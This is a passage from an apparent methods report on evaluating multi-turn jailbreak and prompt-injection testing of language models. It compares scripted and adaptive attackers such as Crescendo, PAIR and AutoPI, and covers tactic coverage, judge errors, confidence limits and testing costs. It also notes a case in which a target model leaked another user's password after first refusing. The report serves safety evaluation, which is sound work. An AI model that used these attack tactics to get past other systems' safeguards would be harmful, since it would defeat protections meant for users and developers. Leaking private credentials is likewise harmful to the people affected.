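Russinovich and colleagues report two success rates for GPT-4, an average of 56.2% and an at-least-once rate of 98%. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) reports that 69.6% of 7,525 attacks on four models succeeded. Comparing that figure with either GPT-4 rate doesn't show which models are safer or which version of the attack is stronger, because the targets, goals, attacker models, budgets and judges all differ.

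Ozmen and Majumdar also found that conversation length can distort comparisons between successful and failed attacks. Their first classifiers predicted an attack's outcome from the conversation's path almost perfectly, scoring 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This came almost entirely from length, because successful attacks stopped after 3.3 turns on average while failed ones used all eight. When Ozmen and Majumdar cut every conversation to six turns, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The same effect probably explains part of a finding in Owiredu-Ashley's pilot, where the average compliance score didn't rise after the second turn. By then the successful conversations had ended, leaving only the ones in which the target resisted.

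The version of Crescendo furthest from the original is in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026), which uses attacks to check whether unlearning has really removed dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Four prepared messages lead up to a multiple-choice question, and the program can replace up to two messages depending on whether the target complies or refuses. In this report's terms, it is a script with branches. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would score 25%.

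Under this attack, five unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B answered between 24.7% and 25.3% of biology questions correctly. All five scored higher when asked directly, with scores of up to 33.2%. An attack that does worse than no attack can't show that the knowledge is gone, or that a live Crescendo would fail to recover it. Diamant and colleagues conclude from the weak results of this and another prepared attack that such models are "relatively safe without full access", which goes further than a test without a live attacker can support. They also report exceptions, including one unlearned model whose score rose from 26.6% to 54.1% under the scripted Crescendo.

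They also tried PAIR but had to drop it because the attacker model gave the answers away. Sometimes it stated the answer outright, which they could detect. At other times it gave hints that steered the target towards the right option, and they found no reliable way to exclude these. The same could happen in a test for harmful content if the attacker writes part of the harmful answer and the target merely repeats it. A tester can check a fixed script for such leaks before using it, but has to check an adaptive attack after every run.

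Two programs can give different success rates even when they implement the same algorithm. GCG searches for its attack strings token by token, and some of the sequences it finds can't be produced by typing any text. *AdversariaLLM* checks for this across the whole conversation, while older programs check only the attacker's string. It found impossible sequences that the older filter had missed in 94% of the attack runs examined. Fixing this and related problems raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, data and algorithm. Faults in chat templates and end-of-turn markers, which show the model who wrote each message, can also affect multi-turn tests.

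### What a report must state

Every report should give the goals, the success criterion, and the target's exact version, settings, hidden instructions and test date. It should specify whether the rate is a single-try or an at-least-once rate, and give the number of successes and attempts. It should also give the judge's error rates, measured separately for each target and attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. The Claude 2 result suggests that these error rates should also distinguish plain refusals from harmless answers. The other requirements depend on the kind of test.

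| | Fixed script | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The full text or a way for auditors to see it, who wrote it, and which models it had already worked on | The attacker model's version, instructions and settings, and whether it sees replies, verdicts or both |
| Budget | Repeats per script, and the tries spent on finding or selecting the scripts | Limits on turns, retries, restarts and total exchanges, set before the test, and the numbers actually used |
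| Stopping | Whether the judge reads every reply or only the last | Which verdict ends an attempt, and whether a judge outside the attack confirmed it |
| Faults in the test | Messages that no longer fit the target's replies | Attacker refusals, loss of the goal, and answers supplied by the attacker |
| Variation | Results from repeated runs of the same scripts | Results from complete reruns with new conversations |

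Testers should also save every message, reply and verdict, because they can rarely correct a comparison later from summary rates alone. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because the records from earlier experiments were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

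## How much of the threat space each test reaches

Two tests can have fully comparable attack success rates, which measure how often a target failed, and still leave most possible attacks untested. Coverage is how many different failures a test could have found. It has three parts: the kinds of harm the goals describe, the kinds of tactic the attacks use, and the weaknesses specific to one target.

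Suppose a company tells its assistant not to write limericks, quote competitors' prices or promise refunds, which are three kinds of harm. A user could pursue any of them with tactics such as asking the assistant to play a pirate or claiming to be its manager. The assistant might also have a weakness that other assistants don't share, such as promising a refund whenever a message contains an order number.

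### Kinds of harm

In both tests, the tester chooses a list of harmful goals beforehand. The goals for PAIR, an adaptive attack, came from JailbreakBench, and a script author could use the same list, so in principle both tests can cover the same harms.

In practice, both kinds of test can lose goals from the list. Selecting scripts for their success reduced the share of fraud in MultiBreak. An adaptive test loses the goals that its attacker model refuses to pursue. Jain and colleagues list such refusals among the limits of their benchmark, and note that human testers can use strategies that models are trained to refuse. The attacker and target have often had similar safety training, so the attacker probably refuses most often on the harms that developers consider most serious. If the tester counts those goals as ones the target resisted, the target will seem safer on those harms than the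 test has shown. Reporting how many goals in each category the attacker never seriously attempted would reveal this problem. Gaps are easier to see with fixed scripts, because a goal without a script is missing from the set.

Both tests find only harms that someone has already listed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed suites help with comparisons but argues that a testing system should also discover new failures. The paper's coverage score counts how many of six threat categories the attacks reached. One success in each category gives a perfect score, so the score doesn't measure how thoroughly the system searched each category.

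### Kinds of tactic

Chao and colleagues gave PAIR's attacker model three sets of instructions, based on role-play, logical appeals and appeals to authority. When they evaluated each set separately, role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. The other two weren't necessarily useless, because they may have reached many of the same goals. But a tester could have dropped both with little change in the score. The score is also weak evidence about tactics outside the three.

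Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, explain why this matters with a short inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target withstands the best attack that uses only tactics of class c. Let C be the set of all classes and S the classes that a test actually tries. Then

min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C

If the limerick assistant withstands role-play in 95% of scenarios, claims of authority in 90% and requests in French in 40%, a test without French will give a result of 90%. An adaptive attacker can also miss a class of attack, even when it is free to use it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts per scenario. When the attacker had to use one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%.

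They then measured how many techniques different attackers used successfully. Their tests covered prompt injection rather than conversations, but the question of how widely an attacker searches is the same. They labelled every attacker's successful texts afterwards, using one procedure and a taxonomy of 34 techniques. The attackers targeted Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, in 949 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark.

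| Attack | Scenarios in which it succeeded | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed text supplied with the benchmark | 10.4% | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 21 |
| PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies beforehand | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, revising the fixed text | 68.2% | 20 |
| AutoPI, one pass through the taxonomy | 24.4% | 26 |
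| AutoPI, one pass plus revisions of what failed | 42.9% | 31 |

The attacker with the highest success rate was among the narrowest. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority, and 95% included an argument that the target had an obligation to comply. The lowest count, 5, comes from a single text, so it is weak evidence about fixed sets in general.

The one pass through the taxonomy is more informative about fixed sets because it works almost like a prepared list. The program writes one text for each of 132 subtypes and never revises a failure, although the model writing the texts does see the surrounding document. It succeeded in only a quarter of the scenarios, but with more techniques than either attacker that had prepared by training or mining strategies. Apparently most of the breadth comes from working through a list of tactics, which a script author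 can do too. Using feedback to revise each failed text up to three times raised the success rate to 42.9% and the number of techniques to 31.

This result is partly circular, because the same taxonomy guided AutoPI's attacks and measured their variety. AutoPI's lead shrinks when the attackers are compared at an equal 98 successes each, which cover 22.9 techniques on average for AutoPI, 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. On a measure of text similarity that doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner did as well as AutoPI or better over the full set of scenarios, though AutoPI led on those where the fixed text had failed.

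Training an attacker can narrow it. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker model against a small target and rewarded it only for success. The attacks were single messages. Tava converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the distances between them. Let d(b, u) be the average distance between the attacks written for goal b after u rounds of training. The share of the original variety that remains is

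ADR(u) = Σ d(b, u) / Σ d(b, 0)

where both sums run over the goals. At the end of training, this share was between 61% and 63% in three separate runs. Meanwhile, the success rate on the first try had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical framing, such as fiction or a thought experiment, accounted for none of the untrained attacker's successes and 63% of the late ones.

The untrained attacker had only 20 successes, however, and the three runs ended with different mixes of tactics. In the last round of training, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another. Some of the lost variety also reflects the attacks getting longer, because long texts tend to look more alike on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the remaining share was 68% to 72%.

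Attack success and variety can rise together. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that the more successful of its trained models also wrote more varied attacks, although successful attacks from an untrained model were slightly more varied than those from the best trained ones. Results may disagree partly because of how variety is measured. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that distance between texts needn't reflect differences in attack style or kind of harm. Ten stories about ten different pirates may score as quite varied even if they all use the same tactic.

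### Weaknesses of one target

Jain and colleagues found large differences between targets on two of their 21 tasks. In the password task, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. In the paper task, the attacker writes a rebuttal to try to get a conference paper accepted despite its low scores. The first results suggested that different models failed on these tasks, so they ran 60 new contests per target on each task, 20 with each of three attacker models.

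| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 tasks, main experiment | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
| Password task, new contests | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Paper task, new contests | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 26 of 60 |

Chance could easily explain the overall difference between Opus and GPT-5.4, yet Opus revealed the password five times as often as GPT-5.4 did. Gemini's overall rate was twice that of Opus, but it hardly ever revealed the password. The top row would badly mislead a developer choosing a model to handle other people's passwords. The contrast held when the researchers repeated the two tasks with Opus as the only attacker.

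In one contest, Opus refused to share another user's credentials and then wrote out the password while explaining how to encode special characters. A script author would have had to guess that a question about encoding would work. In the replay experiment, attacks saved from other models succeeded against Opus in only 2.7% of trials. An attacker that develops its attacks against the target itself is therefore much more likely to find this kind of weakness. But it still needs a task that can expose the weakness, and this one was found only because somebody had written a task with a password in it.

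An overall rate can also hide which weaknesses a repair has fixed. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the target's instructions telling it to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it. Over six tasks, attacks succeeded in 70 of 270 contests with the paragraph and 110 without it. Successes fell from 13 of 45 to none on the paper task, and from 10 to none on a task in which the attacker claims authority over a game shop, but stayed at 18 on the password task.

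### What several attackers find together

If attacker models differ in the attacks they tend to try, running several should widen the search. Jain and colleagues report that three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, with three times as many contests. They count two inputs as distinct if the texts differ at all. Their results for each task can also be used to count the tasks on which an attacker succeeded at least once.

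| Target | Distinct inputs, best attacker | Distinct inputs, all three | Tasks, best attacker | Tasks, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 | 9 | 12 |

The combined number of successful inputs equals the sum of the three attackers' successes, so no two attackers found the same text. That is unsurprising with texts of this length, and it means the ratio mostly reflects the extra contests. If the best attacker had received all the contests and continued to succeed at the same rate, it would have found about 45, 48 and 72 successful inputs, more than the three attackers found together.

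Pooling the attackers added no tasks with Opus as the target, one with GPT-5.4 and three with Gemini. Giving the best attacker more contests might also have produced some of these gains. But there is fairly good evidence that the attackers really differed on the game-shop task. With GPT-5.4 as the target, the GPT-5.4 attacker won three of five contests, while the Opus attacker lost all five of its own and another 15 in a later experiment.

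Pooling the results of several attackers adds little when one of them already achieves nearly every goal. Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendo with four other attacks on GPT-4, and none of the four achieved the one goal that Crescendo missed. Pooling added more in the AutoPI tests, where Damianakis and Psounis compared their own attacker with three others. Those three together used 28 techniques successfully, and the best of them alone used 22.

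A tester can also vary the program around the attacker model. In a competition organized by Jain and colleagues, all participants built their attack programs on the same open model, but their success rates differed by up to 23.3 percentage points. Testers may therefore benefit from trying different instructions before paying for another model.

### What zero successes permits

A target that never fails on a task may still have a substantial failure rate. For n independent attempts without a success, the upper end of the 95% interval that Jain and colleagues use is

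upper limit = z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

If all 15 attempts fail, the upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 20%. The limit falls to 6% after 60 attempts without a success and to 1% after about 380. Fifteen attempts prove little because, even if the true success rate were 20%, all 15 would fail about 3.5% of the time.

The upper limit on the attack success rate applies only to the attacker and goals in the test. On the paper task with Gemini as the target, GPT-5.4 failed in all 20 contests, which gives an upper limit of 16%. Opus won 11 of 20 against the same target, and Gemini won 15 of 20 as the attacker. A tester using only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have concluded that Gemini was fairly safe on a task where it was highly vulnerable.

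This also weakens the result of 0 of 60 for Opus on the paper task. GPT-5.4 was the attacker in a third of those contests, and they provide little evidence about Opus because GPT-5.4 had failed against every target. Without them, the result is 0 of 40, with an upper limit of about 9%.

Even the same attacker may do much better later. In the main experiment, Opus lost all five game-shop contests against Gemini, which put the upper limit on its win rate at 43%. In the later experiment, it won 10 of 15. If its true win rate had been two in three all along, it would have lost the first five contests only about 0.4% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference. The model behind one of the names may have changed, because Jain and colleagues did not record the providers' exact versions and so can't rule this out.

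On six of the 21 tasks, no attacker ever succeeded against any of the three targets. A weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, was also tested as both attacker and target. On one of the six tasks, which involved restocking orders, the attacker won 44 of these 50 contests. That task can therefore be won, so the zeros there are some evidence that the stronger targets are harder to attack. On three of the other five tasks, the attacker lost all 50 contests even against the weaker model. Those tasks may be too hard for the attackers, or the automatic check may miss some successes.

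The check was indeed a problem in one of these three, in which a compliance assistant must not disclose confidential details about a vendor. Opus and Gemini each failed in 0 of 15 contests under the main check, but in 11 and 12 respectively under a broader check that searched the entire output. Some of the additional failures only repeat text that the attacker had supplied, so the true counts lie in between.

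If a tester sends one fixed script 60 times and it never works, the 6% limit applies only to that script. If 60 different scripts all fail, the tester can draw a broader conclusion, but only about scripts of the same kind.

### People compared with programs

People can find attacks that programs miss. Russinovich and colleagues completed nine HarmBench tasks by hand after automated Crescendo had failed on them. They also succeeded by hand on two tasks against Llama-2 70B, one involving hate speech and one sexual content, on which the program had failed in all ten runs. They had designed the attack and knew where the program had failed, so their results show what is possible for experts rather than what a typical tester would achieve.

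Nasr and colleagues held a competition in which the participants together outperformed the automated search. The fixed attack succeeded on none of the selected scenarios. Participants found 265 successful attacks against one of the prompt-based defences and 178 against the other. Nasr's group considers people the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defence, but adds that they are expensive and vary in skill.

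Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges in attacking a language model. Automated approaches had a 69.5% success rate, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Automation did best on challenges that required systematic exploration. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, successful manual attempts were about five times faster.

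The users chose their own methods, and only 5.2% of them used automation. Those few may have been more skilled, and their programs could make many more attempts. People also still decided what to automate. The comparison therefore supports using programs to make more attempts, but it doesn't show that an attacker model working alone would beat a skilled person.

Saved human attacks are much weaker than people attacking live. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tested saved human jailbreaks and Crescendo against gpt-oss-120B on 50 HarmBench goals. The saved jailbreaks succeeded on 8% of the goals and Crescendo on 56%. A collection of human attacks can preserve tactics that an attacker model would never try, but it can't preserve the human tester's ability to find new ones when those stop working.

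The studies that used live human attackers are from 2024 and 2025. Attacker models have improved a great deal since then, so people's advantage over programs may be smaller now.

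## What each test costs and what testers run

Running an adaptive attack takes more resources than running a saved script, and having people attack live usually takes more than either. The size of the difference depends on whether it is measured in model calls, dollars or hours of work.

### Calls per goal

A five-turn script needs five calls to the target and one to the judge, if the judge reads the conversation once at the end. In the automated Crescendo attack by Russinovich and colleagues, a round can take five calls: one to the attacker model, one to the target, one to the refusal judge and two to the judges of success. Ten runs of ten rounds therefore take up to 500 calls per goal. PAIR takes three calls per prompt and allows up to 90 prompts. The table applies these limits to 159 goals, the number in MT-JailBench.

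| Test | Target calls per goal | Attacker and judge calls per goal | All calls, 159 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script, sent once | 5 | 1 | 954 |
| Script, sent 20 times | 100 | 20 | 19,080 |
| PAIR, full budget | 90 | 180 | 42,930 |
| Crescendo, full budget | 100 | 400 | 79,500 |

At its limit, Crescendo takes 83 times as many calls as the script sent once, mostly because it makes more attempts. When both get 100 target calls per goal, Crescendo takes only about four times as many calls in total. A tester with that budget could also send 20 different scripts per goal instead of one script 20 times. This would cover more tactics with the same number of calls, but somebody would have to write 3,180 scripts.

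The figures for PAIR and Crescendo are upper limits, because a run ends when it succeeds and refused messages are not sent to the judges that assess success. A Crescendo run that succeeds in its third round takes at most 15 calls. Chao and colleagues reported an average cost of $0.026 for PAIR on Vicuna, but that figure is dated and applies to the easiest of their seven targets.

An adaptive attack uses most of its allowed rounds when the target is resistant. The 945 contests that Jain and colleagues ran lasted an average of 14 rounds out of a possible 15, or 13,189 in total, because the attacker failed in almost nine out of ten. Each round took one attacker call and one target call, and a program rather than a model checked for success, so the contests took 26,378 calls, or 244 for every success.

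### From calls to dollars

Calls also differ in price. Providers charge by the token, and a chat model receives the whole conversation again at every turn. If each user message has u tokens and each reply has r, a conversation of T turns uses

input tokens = T × u + (u + r) × T(T − 1)/2

output tokens = T × r

Each turn resends the earlier messages and replies as input, and this repeated input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. With 100-token messages and 500-token replies, a five-turn conversation uses 6,500 input tokens and 2,500 output tokens, while a ten-turn conversation uses 28,000 and 5,000.

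Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the target's side of the conversation costs about 15 cents for five turns and 42 cents for ten. If each attacker or judge call costs as much as the average target call in the same test, then for 159 goals the script would cost about $29 sent once and $580 sent 20 times, and Crescendo would cost up to about $3,400. An actual bill could be quite different. Short refusals and cheaper attacker and judge models would lower it, while charges for reasoning before each answer would raise it.

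Jain and colleagues did not log their charges, but they estimated from the saved text that the 945 contests used about 110 million tokens. The contests used older models, but at Fable 5.2's price that many tokens would cost about $880, or 93 cents per contest, if nearly all were input. The contests took 104 hours in total, though a tester can run many at once.

Replaying a saved attack took about seven calls (3,867 calls over 558 trials), compared with 28 for a live contest. But the saved attacks came from the live contests, which had used about 425 calls for each of the 62 sequences the researchers kept. Replaying therefore saves calls mainly for testers who reuse the attacks many times or get them from somebody else.

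Prices are also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The decline is fastest when models first reach a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at five- to tenfold a year.

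These estimates are for a fixed level of performance. A tester checking whether the newest model is safe has to pay that model's price, however cheap last year's models have become. The savings come from the attacker and the judges, which account for four of the five calls in a Crescendo round. If the target's price stayed the same, the $3,400 would fall to just under $900 if those four calls became 13 times cheaper, or to about $1,200 if they became five times cheaper. This assumes that last year's attacker is still good enough for this year's target, which may not be true.

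Scripts are still far cheaper to send, but for a test of this size the difference is no longer large compared with the cost of people's time.

### Work that call counts leave out

Preparing a test can take more runs than the test itself. Jain and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose scenarios, which they reviewed, revised or rejected. They then ran the candidates with stronger and weaker models on each side to find tasks of suitable difficulty. Judging by their calibration records, they did about 1,400 of these runs, roughly 50% more than the 945 contests in the main experiment. Most of these runs used cheaper models, but someone had to decide what to change after each round.

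Deciding what counts as a success took more work. Under the main check, attackers won 108 of the 945 contests. A broader check that searched the whole output found 152 successes. When the researchers excluded replies that mentioned repairing the code from the main count, 97 remained. Choosing between these definitions means reading transcripts to find what each one misses. Thirteen contests had also stopped early on events that did not meet the final definition of success, whereas a script would have run to its end. Nobody can tell how those contests would have continued, so a tester who wanted to know would have to pay for new ones.

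Checking a model judge can cost more than running the script. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 7% of safe replies. To estimate that rate to within three percentage points, a tester needs about 280 replies that people have labelled safe. If three people each spend two minutes on every reply, the labelling takes 28 hours of work. At $50 an hour, that is $1,400, nearly 50 times the estimated cost of sending 159 scripts once. Testers may need to repeat this work for each combination of target and attack, because judges make different errors on different replies.

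Labour makes up nearly the whole cost of attacks by people. In the study behind the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset, the half-hour limits for the first red-teamers alone add up to 480 hours.

Whether it is worth writing scripts by hand depends on how often the tester will use them. Let F be the extra cost of preparing the scripts, and let v(a) and v(s) be the costs of one adaptive test and one scripted test. The scripts pay for themselves after

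n = F / ( v(a) − v(s) )

tests. At half an hour per script and $50 an hour, 159 scripts cost about $4,000. With the estimates above, a scripted test saves over $3,300 compared with a full Crescendo test, so the scripts pay for themselves by the second test. If the attacker and judges became 13 times cheaper, it would take until the fifth. Falling prices therefore weaken the case for handwritten scripts, particularly if the tester has to replace them often because new models pass them all or have seen them in training.

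A model can also write the scripts, as GPT-5 did for Kumarappan and Mujoo. This removes most of the work of writing, but people still have to check that the scripts fit their goals.

### What a simple attacker model achieves

A tester can avoid most of the preparation by giving an ordinary model a short set of instructions and letting it attack the target. Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues tested this approach at IBM in *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (2025). They sorted a larger collection of harmful questions into 100 clusters and took the most central question from each. The targets were two Llama 2 models, Mixtral and GPT-3.5, all long out of date.

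The researchers compared six tactics, using the same model as attacker and target. GPT-3.5 scored each reply from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for full compliance. The table gives the highest score within five turns or attempts, averaged over all questions and targets.

| Tactic | Calls per question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 2 | 1.07 |
| The question, then the same complaint after every reply | 10 | 1.23 |
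| The question, then live follow-ups | 14 | 1.52 |
| A live conversation that conceals the goal at first | 15 | 1.74 |
| Separate attempts, with the attacker seeing earlier replies | 15 | 1.84 |
| Concealed goal, with the best of five candidate messages at each turn | 75 | 2.07 |

The second and third rows come close to comparing fixed messages with live ones. Both tactics open with the harmful question and use five target calls, but one then repeats a sentence saying that the reply isn't what the user needs, while the other writes its follow-ups live. The live follow-ups did better on average, mostly because of Mixtral, where they scored 2.23 against 1.46. On GPT-3.5, the repeated complaint did slightly better, at 1.26 against 1.23. A single repeated sentence is a very weak script, however, so we can't infer much from these results about how a carefully written one would do.

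The tactic that used the most calls needed five times as many as the ordinary concealed conversation and raised the average from 1.74 to 2.07. Statistical tests on three of the targets found a clear difference between the two only on GPT-3.5. On Mixtral, the benefit of extra turns shrank after the third or fourth. Kour and colleagues limited their main results to five turns because the later gains were too small to justify running more.

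The scores were low. A 2 on this scale is a cautious reply that gives a warning or general information, so even the best tactic typically drew little harmful information from these models. An average also can't show how many conversations ended in a serious failure. Kour and colleagues conclude that models can serve as attackers without special training, but become less effective as targets become better aligned. They checked several dozen of the judge's verdicts by hand and acknowledge that the judge needs fuller validation.

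Choosing a better attacker may help more than paying for more calls. In the IBM study, Mixtral was the strongest attacker against all four targets. The newer models in the experiment by Jain and colleagues also had no special training as attackers. In 315 contests each, Claude Opus 4.6 won 53, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17, so a tester using GPT-5.4 would have found about a third as many failures as one using Opus while paying for about as many calls.

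### What developers and evaluators run

Developers report multi-turn results in system cards and mostly use them to compare a model with its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers single-turn and multi-turn tests of harmful requests. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single-turn requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Either result alone would give the wrong impression of how the model had changed. Both results compare the model with earlier ones, so they don't show how often a determined user would succeed.

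Anthropic also tested the model with the safety instructions it uses on its own chat site, and these improved the results in both settings. Companies that build on the model without those instructions may see worse behaviour than users of the site.

Developers also spend effort renewing these tests. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a set of multi-turn tests on election integrity, in which Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline replies than Opus 4.8. Anthropic also noticed that Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than is desirable for reducing harm to the user, which a success rate alone would not show.

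For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with changes in how people misuse models. It found that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models had. This timing matters because two models that both eventually refuse can differ in how much help they give before refusing, which testers can't see from the final reply alone.

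OpenAI uses fixed messages in its Production Benchmarks and live messages from simulated users on topics such as self-harm. A simulated user in distress adapts to the model's replies but isn't necessarily trying to defeat its safeguards. Results from these simulated users help show how the model treats ordinary vulnerable people, rather than how well it withstands an attacker.

Google also used saved and new attacks in its 2025 tests of Gemini 2.5. A program, rather than a model, judged the attacks. Google used the results to evaluate its safety training.

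Anthropic searches for the worst case separately, using external testers and crowd workers whom it pays for adversarial testing, among other tasks. It reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. How reassuring that is depends on who searched and for how long. The card also describes a live test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored within the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people instead of real ones.

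Outside evaluators also use both fixed scripts and adaptive attackers. Microsoft's PyRIT toolkit supports both, so two companies that say they tested with it may have run very different tests. The aiXamine suite routinely uses PAIR, which suggests that even a service that tests many models can afford an adaptive attacker.

Cost still limits how much evidence the live tests provide. Judging from its figures, Cisco ran only about a hundred multi-turn conversations per model, against 2,006 single-turn prompts. Because of cost, He et al. ran adaptive attacks on only 40 of their 420 cases. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 5 points with 420 cases and 15 points with 40. With so few cases, a tester could easily miss a ten-point improvement between two versions of a model.
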